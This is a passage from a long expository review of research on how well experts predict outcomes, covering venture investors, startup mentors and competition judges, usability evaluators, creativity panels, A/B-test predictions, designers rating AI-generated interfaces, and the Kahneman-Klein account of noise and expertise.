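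The firm's scores for a company's team predicted whether the company would raise $1 million. After adjustments for industry and other factors, they did not predict whether it would raise $10 million or survive. Product scores predicted the larger sums and a lower risk of failure. Jang and Kaplan think this fits earlier findings that investors give founders too much weight. But their evidence on this firm is mixed, because after they adjusted for industry and date, product scores predicted the firm's decisions and team scores no longer did.

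### Judges who do not invest

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Venture Mentoring Service, experts judge startups without funding them. When an entrepreneur joins, a staff member writes a short summary of the idea in a standard format and sends it to all the active mentors, who are mostly experienced entrepreneurs and executives. Each mentor decides independently whether to volunteer, without meeting the founders. *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) used the share of mentors who volunteered as a rating of the idea. Founders never learned this figure, and the service aimed to give each of them two to four mentors at the start regardless of how many had volunteered, so the rating could hardly affect how the startups fared.

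Of the 652 ventures that joined between 2005 and 2012, 22.4% eventually had regular sales. Ventures rated one standard deviation higher were 5.4 percentage points more likely to have them, or 3.8 points after adjusting for sector, patents and other known characteristics. The chance rose with the rating mainly among ventures rated above average, so the mentors were recognising good ideas as well as avoiding bad ones. Conference reviewers and wine judges seemed better at spotting bad papers and wines than good ones.

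The mentors' interest predicted sales in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, especially for ideas that came from academic research or had patent protection. It did not predict sales in consumer products, consumer web and mobile, or business software. The published version of the study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, covers 537 ventures and 251 experts and reports the same pattern. Scott and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a software company can change its product cheaply, so it often ends up selling something other than what the mentors read about. A company with a patented medical device is less able to change its product.

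In the industries where the mentors' ratings were informative, only interest from mentors outside the venture's industry predicted sales. This does not show that outsiders are better judges, because more of them read each summary (about 110, compared with 30 insiders), and averaging therefore removed more of the noise.

Forecasts were at first more accurate at the Canadian Innovation Centre, which assessed inventions for a fee. An analyst spent five to seven hours on each idea, rated it on 37 features and agreed with colleagues on a grade from A to E. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) followed 559 ideas from 1989 to 1993, of which 60 reached the market. The share that reached the market was 71% for ideas graded A, 24% for B, 20% for C, 4% for D and 1% for E.

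If grades A to C count as predictions of success, the analysts were correct for 78.9% of the ideas. Predicting that every idea would fail would have been correct for 89.3%, but of no use to an inventor. A fairer measure is the correlation between prediction and outcome, which was 0.38.

The analysts did worse on 465 later ideas, from 1994 to 2001. Their accuracy rose to 81.1%, but this was because they gave fewer good grades. About 18% of the ideas graded A to C reached the market, compared with 7% of the rest, a correlation of only 0.15. Inventors also saw their grades before deciding whether to continue, so some forecasts may have come true because inventors took the advice.

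### Business competitions

In a startup competition, founders pitch to a panel of judges whose scores decide who wins. Howell (2020), in *Reducing information frictions in venture capital*, compared ventures just above and just below the cut-off in 87 American competitions. Such ventures should be about equally good, yet winning a round raised the chance of outside funding by about 35%. The smallest estimate in the 2017 working paper is an increase of 8.5 percentage points, compared with the 24% of all ventures that found funding. The judges or their firms invested in almost none of the ventures, so the effect came mainly from the judges' approval.

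Meeting judges can also affect participants' later careers. Howell and Nanda (2019), in *Networking Frictions in Venture Capital, and the Gender Gap in Entrepreneurship*, used random variation in the number of venture capitalists on judging panels at a Harvard competition. Male participants who met more of them were more likely to later found a venture-backed startup, and the effect was much smaller for women.

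In Howell's 87 competitions, too, judges' rankings predicted funding, survival and employment, even where ventures never learned their ranks. Among both winners and losers, ranking one decile higher was associated with a 1.8-percentage-point higher chance of funding, so the best and worst deciles would differ by about 16 points. As in Chicago, team scores best predicted early success, but only scores for the technology or product predicted an eventual sale or stock market listing.

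In a much larger competition in Nigeria, judges' scores did not predict how businesses would be doing three years later. The government programme YouWiN! received 23,844 applications in 2011, and 20 trained judges scored 4,517 full business plans without seeing the applicants' names. Of the 2,400 semi-finalists, 480 won on their scores and 720 won by lottery, with an average award of almost $50,000. McKenzie and Sansone followed more than 1,050 winners and a similar number of non-winners in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*. The scores were unrelated to survival, employment, sales or profits in either group.

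Range restriction can't easily explain this. The semi-finalists were about half of those who submitted plans, and with over 1,000 firms in each group, even a correlation of 0.1 should have been detectable. The money mattered far more than the scores. After three years, 93.6% of the winners were running a business, compared with 58.4% of the others. Since most winners were chosen by lottery, better plans cannot account for much of that gap.

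The reported effects are easier to compare as correlations:

| Judges | Ventures | Outcome | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners at a venture firm | Funded only | Return multiple | 0.10 |
| MIT mentors | 652 | Regular sales | 0.13 |
| Canadian analysts, 1989–1993 | 559 | Any sales | 0.38 |
| Canadian analysts, 1994–2001 | 465 | Any sales | 0.15 |
| American competition judges | 4,328 | Outside funding | 0.12 |
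| Nigerian competition judges | Over 2,100 | Survival, employment, sales, profits | About 0 |

Most of these are close to the 0.09 between grant scores and citations. The highest figure comes from analysts who spent hours on each idea and predicted an outcome only about 18 months away. It is also one of the cases where the judges' advice could have influenced the result. Only the first outcome is the return a venture investor wants. In Canada, even among ideas that reached the market, those with a C had a median return of −13%.

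### Skill, luck and learning

Enormous successes are so rare that it is hard to tell a good investor from a lucky one. Suppose that 1% of startups become enormous successes, and that a skilled investor picks them three times as often, or 3% of the time. The chance that she finds none in 50 investments is 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%. An investor who picks 50 startups at random has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ chance of finding at least one, which is 39%.

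After 50 investments each, the skilled investor has more outliers than the unskilled one 62% of the time, the same number 26% of the time, and fewer 12% of the time. A single success is weak evidence of skill because, if one investor in ten has this much skill, only 18% of the investors with at least one outlier are skilled.

Telling the two apart with an error rate of around 5% in either direction would take about 500 investments each. The Chicago firm had made just over 140 by the end of 2024, after more than nine years. At that pace, it would need over 30 years to make 500, and several more to see how the last ones turned out.

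This makes it risky to learn from experience. A skilled investor with no outlier successes may abandon a good method, and a lucky investor may teach colleagues a useless one. Investors could learn faster from early signs such as the next round of funding, but they would partly be learning to predict what other investors like.

Venture firms with good past returns tend to have good later returns, and this pattern is stronger than in other kinds of private equity. Skill would produce this pattern, but so would reputation. Founders want investors who have backed famous companies, so one lucky success can bring a firm better deals for years. Returns may also persist because a firm keeps investing in the same industry or region during a long boom.

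*Is the VC Partnership More than the Sum of its Partners?* (Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) tracked individual partners as they moved between firms. It found differences in skill even between partners investing at the same firm at the same time, and estimated that the partners mattered two to five times as much as the firm. The firm's name therefore cannot fully explain investment results. But a partner who backed a famous company keeps that reputation when she moves, so the finding does not fully separate her judgment from her access to good deals.

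### Investors against models

Simple statistical models have long competed with experts at predicting venture outcomes. *The Effectiveness of Simple Decision Heuristics* (Astebro and Elhedhli, 2006) found that merely counting a venture's good and bad features predicted 86.0% of outcomes in later data. However, if about one idea in ten reached the market, as in the Canadian samples, predicting failure every time would have done slightly better.

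In Åstebro and Koehler's later sample, the analysts were 81.1% accurate, compared with 72.0% and 66.2% for two statistical models. This comparison favours the analysts, because Åstebro and Koehler had set the models to identify about three quarters of the successes in the earlier data. The analysts identified only 14 of the 40 later successes and gained accuracy by predicting failure more often.

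In a study of firms in Nigeria, machine learning with 566 possible predictors did little better than models with a handful of variables. The best models identified only about 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, compared with 10% for random guessing. According to a World Bank summary of the study, one test of abstract reasoning often predicted success as well as the more elaborate models.

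Language models appear to do much better. For VCBench, Chen and colleagues compiled 9,000 anonymous profiles of American founders, most of whom started their companies between 2010 and 2018. The profiles list only the education, jobs and exits that came before the company was founded. A founder counts as successful if the company sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or raised more than that. In the set, 9% of founders were successful, compared with 1.9% of startups at the same stage in the real world.

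GPT-4o had the best overall score of the nine models tested. Of the founders it picked, 29.1% had succeeded, 3.2 times the base rate. At leading venture firms, 5.6% of early investments succeed, 2.9 times the firms' own base rate. DeepSeek-V3 was right about 59.1% of its picks but found only 3.0% of the successful founders. Chen and colleagues conclude that several models outperform top investors, but warn that these multiples may not hold at the real success rate.

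If GPT-4o picked the same shares of successful and unsuccessful founders in a pool with 1.9% successes, about 7.4% of its picks would succeed, or 3.9 times the base rate. The change of base rate is therefore a smaller problem for GPT-4o than the benchmark itself, which seems easier than investing. The benchmark counts a founder as unsuccessful only if the company started small and never achieved an exit or substantial further funding, which leaves out companies that did moderately well. Real investors have to tell future giants from those companies too. They also have to persuade founders to take their money and agree on a price, whereas a model can pick a celebrated founder whom every investor wants to fund.

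The models might also have known the answers. They learned from text written after many of these companies had succeeded or failed, so a model that recognised a founder could recall the outcome instead of predicting it. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking models to identify 300 successful founders from their records. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 77.0% when little except the founder's name had been removed, and 15.1% from the final profiles. Without web search, DeepSeek-R1 identified 17.2% and 1.3%, respectively.

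Recognising even 1.3% of successful founders could matter for a model that makes few picks. At that rate, recognition could account for over 40% of DeepSeek-V3's correct picks. GPT-4o found 16.2% of the successful founders, so recognition at the same rate would account for less than a tenth of its correct picks. When GPT-4o saw the less anonymous records, the share of its picks that succeeded rose from 29.1% to 45.8%. Those records also contained more detail, but Chen and colleagues suspect that knowledge of the outcomes was the main reason for the rise.

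Even with names removed, a model trained in the 2020s can benefit from hindsight. Its training data includes which industries and technologies flourished in the 2010s, information that investors at the time did not have, so it can rate founders in those fields more highly without identifying them.

Company profiles can also contain information from the wrong date. Maarouf, Feuerriegel and Pröllochs (2024) found in *A Fused Large Language Model for Predicting Startup Success* that companies' descriptions of themselves on the website Crunchbase helped a model predict success across 20,172 profiles. Such a test is fair only if the descriptions date from before the outcome, because companies rewrite them as they grow. Jang and Kaplan make a similar objection to an earlier machine learning study that used a database's current information to judge investors' past choices.

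A fair comparison would have investors and models rate the same new pitches, then wait about a decade for the exits. A venture firm could get an answer sooner by using its archived pitches. It could give them to a model trained only on text from before the firm made its decisions, and compare the model's ratings with the partners' original scores. The test would need to include the pitches that the partners turned down.

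## Design critique

Design is one of the few fields where researchers can compare large numbers of expert judgments with what happened next. When a designer changes a web page, the company can show the new page to some visitors and the old one to the rest. The designer can then find out within weeks whether the change worked, while a venture investor may wait a decade to learn whether she chose well.

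Design critics find problems, such as a button that users will overlook, and rank alternatives, such as three versions of a logo. Researchers measure the first by how much critics' lists of problems overlap, and the second by how closely their ratings or choices agree.

### Finding problems

Usability specialists look for features that make a product hard to use. In a *heuristic evaluation* they check it against general design principles. In a *cognitive walkthrough* they go through a task and ask at each step whether a new user would know what to do. In a *thinking-aloud study* they watch users who say what they are thinking as they work.

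Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003), in *The evaluator effect*, reviewed 11 studies of these methods. They measured *any-two agreement*, which is the number of problems on both of two evaluators' lists divided by the number on either list, averaged over all pairs of evaluators. If two evaluators each list 10 problems and share four, they have named 16 problems between them, and their agreement is 25%. (According to MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, Hertzum and Jacobsen considered kappa but found it unsuitable. Kappa requires the number of items that both judges passed over, and nobody can count the problems that nobody listed.)

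Average agreement between evaluators in the 11 studies ranged from 5% to 65%, and none of the three methods was consistently better than the others. Hertzum and Jacobsen call these differences between evaluators' lists the *evaluator effect*, and they found it among experienced evaluators as well as novices.

Some disagreement remains even when evaluators watch the same users. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators analysed the same four videotaped sessions and together found 93 problems. All four found 20% of the problems, while 46% were found by only one evaluator. These figures imply an any-two agreement of between 36% and 48%. The evaluators agreed more on severe problems. All four found 41% of these, though 22% were still found by only one.

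The Danish usability specialist Rolf Molich has led a series of such comparisons among working professionals. In the first, four commercial laboratories tested the same calendar program with users they recruited themselves. Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources* gives the results:

| Laboratory | Test sessions | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 98 |
| C | 4 | 25 |
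| D | 5 | 35 |

The four laboratories found only one problem in common, and over 90% of each laboratory's problems appeared on no other list. The laboratories had different users, so the differences do not all come from the experts. In the ninth comparison, however, 35 professionals watched the same five videos of people using a car rental website. Together they reported more than 200 problems, but only a few appeared on more than half of the lists. The professionals also often disagreed widely about how severe a problem was.

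Specialists may not notice how little they agree. In *Usability Inspections by Groups of Specialists*, 11 specialists inspected a website alone and then met in groups to combine their findings. On average, any two specialists' findings overlapped by only 9%, yet they felt they largely agreed. They treated their different observations as evidence for the same underlying problems.

Evaluators can overlap little even when all the problems they report are real. If two evaluators each find a share *p* of the real problems, independently and without false alarms, their any-two agreement is *p*/(2 − *p*). MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* puts typical agreement at about 17% when evaluators choose their own methods, tasks and users. Evaluators who each found 29% of the problems would produce that figure. Referees for *The BMJ* found about 30% of planted errors, so two of them would overlap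 about as little, even though all the errors were real.

But evaluators who raised many false alarms could also overlap by 17%. Hertzum and Jacobsen think vague criteria sometimes lead evaluators to accept anything as a problem. Nobody planted the problems in these studies, so the evaluators' lists cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from missed problems and how much from false alarms.

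Hertzum and Jacobsen recommend using several evaluators. Combining their lists differs from averaging scores because a problem makes the list if even one evaluator reports it. Five independent evaluators who each found 29% of the problems would together find 82%. The combined list would also include all their false alarms, and a company with 200 reported problems would still have to decide which to fix first.

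### Ranking by consensus

The psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the most widely used method for rating creative work, the *consensual assessment technique*, in 1982. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A scattered CAT*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers collect work that people produced for the same or a similar task, such as making a collage.
2. They recruit judges who know the field, usually between five and ten.
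3. Each judge sees the works in a different random order and rates their creativity, without training, discussion or a definition of creativity. Judges compare the works with one another, so a student's poster does not compete with a Picasso.
4. When the task is new, judges also rate technical execution and aesthetic appeal, so that researchers can check whether creativity is something separate.
5. Researchers calculate the panel's reliability, usually with a statistic called *Cronbach's alpha*. If it is at least 0.70, they use the combined ratings as the measure of creativity.

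Alpha describes the panel's average, not a single judge. The Spearman-Brown formula can be turned around to estimate the reliability of one judge:

reliability of one judge = alpha / (k − (k − 1) × alpha)

where k is the number of judges. Jeffries (2015), in *A CAT with caveats*, had 16 professional graphic designers, with 17 years of experience on average, rate 60 pieces of student work. Half the designers rating each task had instructions to ignore technical execution. The table also includes an experiment that Cseh and Jeffries describe, in which poets and college students rated more than 200 poems.

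| Judges | Work | Panel's alpha | One judge (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 designers | Typography | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 8 designers, ignoring technique | Typography | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 8 designers | Images | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 8 designers, ignoring technique | Images | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 10 poets | Poems | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 10 students | Poems | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 106 students | Poems | 0.94 | 0.13 |

All four panels of designers passed the 0.70 reliability threshold, but a single designer was about as reliable as a single journal referee. If scores follow a bell curve, two designers whose ratings correlate at 0.25 to 0.36 would agree on which of two works is better 58% to 62% of the time. The threshold also becomes easier to pass as the panel grows. A panel of 21 judges, the largest number Amabile used in 1982, would reach 0.70 even if each judge had a reliability of 0.10.

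Jeffries' conditions also favoured agreement by widening the range of scores. He chose works with a wide range of grades, five at each of six levels, and told the designers to spread their scores evenly. In his earlier pilot studies, which did not control the range this way, alpha was only 0.56 and 0.69. A client choosing among three competent logos should probably expect less agreement than the table suggests.

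The poetry experiment shows that alpha can mislead when panels differ in size. The 106 students seemed more reliable than the ten poets, but one poet was as reliable as about three or four students. In other fields the advantage of expertise is smaller or absent. Cseh and Jeffries cite a study of fashion illustrations that found no difference between how well three experts agreed with one another and how well three novices did. They also cite a study in which novices' and critics' ratings of films correlated very highly. In one of Jeffries' pilot studies, less experienced judges agreed with one another more than the experts did, but they ranked the works differently from the experts and gave different reasons.

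So agreement cannot show which group is right, and Amabile's technique is not meant to. It defines a work as creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree that it is. If all the judges share a bias, such as a dislike of ornament, that bias affects which works count as creative. This is acceptable for a psychologist who wants to know what a field admires, but a company usually wants to know what effect a design will have.

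### Testing designs on users

An *A/B test* randomly assigns visitors to the current version of a page or a new one and compares the two groups on a measure chosen in advance, such as purchases or clicks. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change to the page.

*Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook et al., 2009) reports that only about a third of the ideas tested there improved the measure they were meant to improve. Another third made no significant difference, and the rest made it worse. Teams had built each one because someone believed in it. Teams sometimes test only the ideas they doubt, which would lower the success rate, but Amazon commonly tested every new feature and also succeeded less than half the time.

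*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects success rates from several companies. It also estimates how many apparent successes are flukes, assuming a test detects a real improvement 80% of the time.

| Company | Changes that improved the target measure | Apparent successes that are probably false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% |
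| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% |

The low figures probably reflect both poor judgment and the difficulty of improving a page that a company has already tested many times. They also cover only the ideas the company chose to test, so the table cannot show whether the experts chose better than chance. If only 2% of the rejected ideas would have worked, a 10% success rate would be evidence of considerable skill.

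Asking people to predict the results is a more direct test. Before Microsoft tested six designs for a house-search box, the company that had designed them ran a contest to guess the winner. Three of the 21 people who guessed were right, and random guessing would have produced three or four correct answers. The winning design raised referral revenue by almost 10%. In a separate quiz, more than 200 people predicted whether each of eight A/B tests had produced a win for A, a win for B or no significant difference. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, compared with 2.7 expected from random guessing. Nobody got six right, although about four in 200 random guessers would have.

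The quiz probably understates how well people predict results, because Kohavi and his team used it to convince colleagues that they were bad at predicting and may have chosen surprising cases. The respondents were also not necessarily designers. Experiments sometimes confirm expert advice. Usability specialists had long recommended labeling buttons with a word for the action, and replacing a magnifying glass icon with the word "Search" on Microsoft's home page increased searches by 1.23%.

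Many design choices may have little effect on the measure. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* (2021) analysed 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform and estimated that about 70% of the effects were truly zero. Kohavi's *A/B Testing Replication Crisis* (2026) describes ten new tests of four popular design patterns. The tests found surprisingly small effects and suggested that most claims of large improvements are highly exaggerated. When two versions perform equally well, an expert who strongly prefers one is wrong about the measure, but the mistake does the company no harm.

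### What the measure leaves out

An A/B test provides ground truth about whichever measure the company chooses. On Microsoft's video site, moving an advertisement from before the first video to after it raised viewers' return rate by just over 2%. It also cut the number of advertisements shown by more than half, and the extra loyalty was not worth the lost revenue. A designer who predicted that viewers would prefer the later advertisement would have been right, even though the change made the company less money.

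Companies can include some of the harm to users in the measure. Microsoft's advertising team wanted to add three offers to the home page and expected them to bring in tens of thousands of dollars a day. In a 12-day test, clicks and page views each fell by 0.35%. The experimenters priced the lost clicks based partly on the cost of buying the same traffic from search engines. The loss exceeded the expected revenue, so Microsoft dropped the idea.

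Other harms are harder to measure. Hiding the link for cancelling a subscription might increase revenue throughout a short test, but customers who felt cheated might leave a year later. A page can also increase sales on average even if blind customers, who are too few to change the result, cannot use it. In *A Dirty Dozen*, Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) call finding the right measures one of the key challenges for organisations that run such tests.

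A failed test is therefore strong evidence against a designer who predicted more sales, but weak evidence against one who said the page would be clearer or fairer. The second designer, like an editor who appeals to literary merit, should still be able to name an observation that would prove her wrong. It is easy enough to test clarity by asking users afterwards what they understood from the page.

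### Designers and generated interfaces

AI systems can now produce several versions of a screen in moments, so people spend more of their effort choosing among them. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 designers each judged the same 600 pairs of mobile screens, making 12,000 choices in total. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated the screens from written descriptions.

Two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, close to the agreement implied by the graphic designers' ratings of student work. Averaging the 20 designers' votes would give a reliability of about 0.87, well above Amabile's threshold, even though two designers disagreed, on average, on more than a third of the pairs.

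Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and only 54% to 57% for login screens, media players, camera screens and pages of terms. The designers also differed widely on what counts as a strong preference. One designer called a screen "much better" than the other in fewer than 1% of choices, and another did so in over 90%.

It is unclear how expert these judges were. *DesignPref* describes them as professionals with at least a year of experience. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) reports identical agreement figures, apparently from the same data, but describes the judges as ranging from students who had taken a design course to people whose jobs involved design. They also worked fast, spending nine seconds per pair based on the first paper's estimate of 90 minutes, or 15 to 24 seconds based on the second paper's 2.5 to 4 hours. Inexperience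 and haste could both have made their judgments noisier.

Much of the disagreement nevertheless seems stable. Thirteen of the judges returned to the 106 pairs that had split the group 10–10 or 11–9, and explained their choices. They kept 92.7% of their original choices, but this overstates their consistency because they could see those choices. Their explanations are better evidence, since they showed the same priorities from one set of screens to another. When the researchers split the screen descriptions randomly in half, the correlation between a judge's emphasis in one half and in the other was 0.92 for readability over visual polish and 0.84 for simplicity over completeness.

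If tastes are personal, a model trained on one designer's choices might predict her other choices better than a model trained on everyone's. In *DesignPref*, a model trained on 360 of a designer's choices predicted 60.2% of her other choices on average. The same kind of model predicted 57.5% when trained on all 20 designers' choices, which was 20 times as much data. Peng and colleagues conclude that pooling preferences loses information about individuals.

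The difference is only 2.7 percentage points, and the pooled model had not learned all of the designers' shared preferences. The 2026 paper's figures imply that about 70% of choices matched the majority, so a perfect model of the majority would have been right about 70% of the time. The 2026 method, which looks up how earlier judges voted on similar screens, reached 61.1% without any data on the new person. Adding eight of her own choices raised that to 62.1%, a smaller gain than the one from making better use of the shared data.

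Peng and colleagues also had 12 new users compare freshly generated screens. Screens selected by the personalised model won 60% of their comparisons, against 51% for those selected by an AI judge using the user's written description of her tastes. However, they did not include screens selected by the same model without personalisation, so the advantage may come mostly from preferences that people share.

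### Disagreement without a right answer

For one pair of screens inviting users to upgrade an app, half the designers preferred a light theme and half a dark one. If the split came from independent errors, averaging over more designers would help. But if some people simply prefer dark screens, adding designers only gives a more precise estimate of the split. If 55% of all designers preferred the dark version, a panel of 1,000 would almost certainly identify the majority's choice, but the other 45% would still prefer the light one.

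With three designs, there may be no majority favourite. Suppose one designer ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever design the company picks, a majority would rather have a different one. The panel can still average its rankings, but all three designs tie.

Designers may disagree because their judgments are noisy or because their preferences differ, and low agreement alone doesn't show which. As with grant reviewers, researchers can separate the two by asking the same designers again without showing them their earlier answers. Even if the disagreement persists, there may still be a right answer, because a designer can make the same mistake every time. Testing screens with people who have poor eyesight can settle a dispute about which one they can read, while a company can let users choose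 if the dispute is about which colour people like.

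## Why experts disagree and what makes their judgments better

Two designers judging a screen, or two reviewers judging a grant, may disagree because one is stricter, because they care about different things, or because one was in a hurry. Each cause needs a different remedy, and most remedies don't correct a mistake that both judges make. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an introduction to their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare judges to teams at a shooting arcade, whose shots can scatter (noise) or land together off target (bias).

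### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The book divides noise into two parts. *Level noise* is the difference between strict and lenient judges. *Pattern noise* arises when a judge scores a particular item higher or lower than her usual strictness would suggest. Some of it is stable, as when a reviewer always favours clinical trials. The rest, *occasion noise*, changes with her mood, tiredness or what she has just read.

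In this invented example, two reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 10, and score them again some weeks later without remembering their first scores.

| Reviewer | Proposal | Two scores | Panel's average | Level | Stable pattern | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trial | 9, 7 | 6 | +1 | +1 | +1, −1 |
| 1 | Survey | 3, 5 | 4 | +1 | −1 | −1, +1 |
| 2 | Trial | 3, 5 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −1, +1 |
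| 2 | Survey | 5, 3 | 4 | −1 | +1 | +1, −1 |

Reviewer 1's first score for the trial is 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9. A funder who saw only the first scores would think Reviewer 1 much preferred the trial and Reviewer 2 preferred the survey. When they score again, both prefer the trial by two points. A funder therefore cannot tell lasting differences of opinion from passing ones with only one round of scores.

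*Precision in the Face of Noise*, a paper on radiotherapy, gives the book's equations. Mean squared error is bias² + noise², and noise² is level noise² + pattern noise², where pattern noise includes occasion noise. In the example, level noise, occasion noise and the rest of pattern noise each have a variance of 1, so noise² is 3. The proposals' averages also have a variance of 1, so they account for a quarter of the variance in scores, which is typical of a single grant review. The table would look the same if the two proposals were equally good and both reviewers overrated trials by two points.

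In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) measured these parts in 239,521 ratings by 12,649 experts on H1 Connect. Specialists use this website to recommend published biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional. Differences in how strict the experts were accounted for 26% of the variance in ratings, and differences between papers accounted for 18%. When the model also allowed each expert to weigh qualities such as novelty differently, the experts' share rose to 61% and the combined share of papers and journals fell to 7%.

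The 61% is probably too high. By another measure in the same study, the full model explains only 42% of the variance, which is hard to reconcile with experts and papers together accounting for 68%. The experts also chose the labels that described each paper, such as "new finding", so an expert impressed by a paper may have given it flattering labels as well as a high rating. The 26% may include more than strictness, because experts choose which papers to recommend, and one who recommends only outstanding papers will look lenient. Most papers had a single rating, which makes all these shares harder to separate. At the Norwegian funders, strictness caused little of the disagreement.

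Ward and colleagues found that the gender and location of authors and experts explained less than 1% of the variance, and concluded that "the problem is noise, not bias". But they tested only a few biases. If all the experts overrated surprising results, this would appear in the study's model as a real difference between papers.

### Disagreement that is not error

Kahneman and his co-authors define noise as *unwanted* variation in judgments. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony gives the example of two doctors who make different diagnoses, so at least one of them must be wrong. When two editors disagree about a novel, it is less clear that either is wrong.

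In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, the philosopher David Hume thought that some people judge art better than others because they notice more, have practised, have compared many works and are free of prejudice. He took the shared verdict of such people as the standard of taste. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which one man tastes leather in a barrel of wine and another tastes iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. But Hume also accepted that people can disagree without either being mistaken, as when a young reader prefers Ovid's love poetry and an older one prefers Tacitus's histories.

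Stable pattern noise can come from errors or from differences in values. If Reviewer 1 favours trials because she overestimates how many recruit enough patients, her extra point is an error, and records of past trials could correct it. If she favours them because she thinks testing treatments matters more than describing diseases, she and Reviewer 2 have different values, and the funder has to decide what its money is for. Averaging the scores would leave that decision to whoever happened to be on the panel.

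### When experience produces skill

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and nurses who often judged well at a glance. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein found that they largely agreed on when to trust an expert.

They treat intuition as recognition, in which a cue brings back something the expert has learned. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. When researchers questioned them about particular cases, they identified a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Such skill has two conditions:

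1. The environment must be regular enough for the cues to predict the outcome. They need not predict it every time, since a good bet in poker can still lose.
2. The expert must have enough practice, with feedback, to learn the cues.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A publisher that promotes the books it expects to sell runs a similar but milder risk, because the promotion itself can raise sales.

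Confidence and reputation are poor substitutes for the two conditions. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, even though statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity. Burgman and McBride asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts ranked one another consistently, but the rankings were a poor guide to how well they answered.

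Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992) argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different tasks. Livestock judges, astronomers and chess masters performed well, whereas stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some of their tasks and poorly at others. Experts tended to do better when they judged things rather than human behaviour, when the material did not change, and when the task was repetitive, could be broken into parts and came with feedback. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) likewise found that accuracy in weather forecasting varied much more between tasks than between forecasters.

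These conditions predict limited skill in all five fields described so far, though for different reasons:

| Task | Regularity | Feedback | Measured skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in papers | High, since the error is in the manuscript | Reviewers rarely learn what they missed | About 30% of planted errors found |
| Predicting a paper's citations | Limited | Years later, and affected by publication | Correlations of 0.05 and 0.22 at one conference |
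| Choosing grants | Low | Years later, and almost none on rejected projects | Correlation of about 0.09 with citations |
| Choosing books | Low for major hits | Sales, which marketing affects | Useful on average, poor for hits |
| Choosing startups | Low, but higher for patented hardware | Often eight to 12 years later | Correlations mostly from 0 to 0.15 |
| Predicting A/B tests | Low, since most effects are tiny | Within weeks | Close to chance in two small tests |

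Designers who run A/B tests get fast feedback but learn little from it, because the results follow few consistent patterns. Errors are regular enough for reviewers to learn to spot them, but reviewers rarely get feedback on their judgments.

Experts do fairly poorly at all six tasks, so the table cannot show that skill appears when both conditions hold. The MIT mentors provide better evidence, because they could predict sales for hardware but not for software, where products change more easily.

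This reasoning can also become circular. Kahneman and Klein infer that long-term political events are unpredictable partly because experts have consistently failed to predict them. Experts' failures can't count against the theory if each one is taken as proof of an irregular environment. An independent check is to see whether a statistical model can predict the outcome from the same information. The models of Nigerian businesses also missed most of the future successes, which suggests that the environment there really was hard to predict.

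### Averaging and discussion

Averaging independent scores reduces noise, and it does so much more when the scores come from different reviewers than when one reviewer scores twice. In the invented example, the noise in one score has a variance of 3. If one reviewer scores the proposal twice, averaging her scores lowers the variance only to 2.5, because her strictness and preferences stay the same. If two reviewers drawn at random score it once each, averaging lowers it to 1.5.

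Averaging reduces bias much less when judges have had similar training. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that averaging twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, although it reduces noise to 29% of a single judge's.

Two procedures are designed to keep the benefits of discussion while limiting deference to colleagues. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert makes a private estimate, discusses the differences with the group and then makes a second private estimate. The organiser averages the second set, so the experts don't have to agree.

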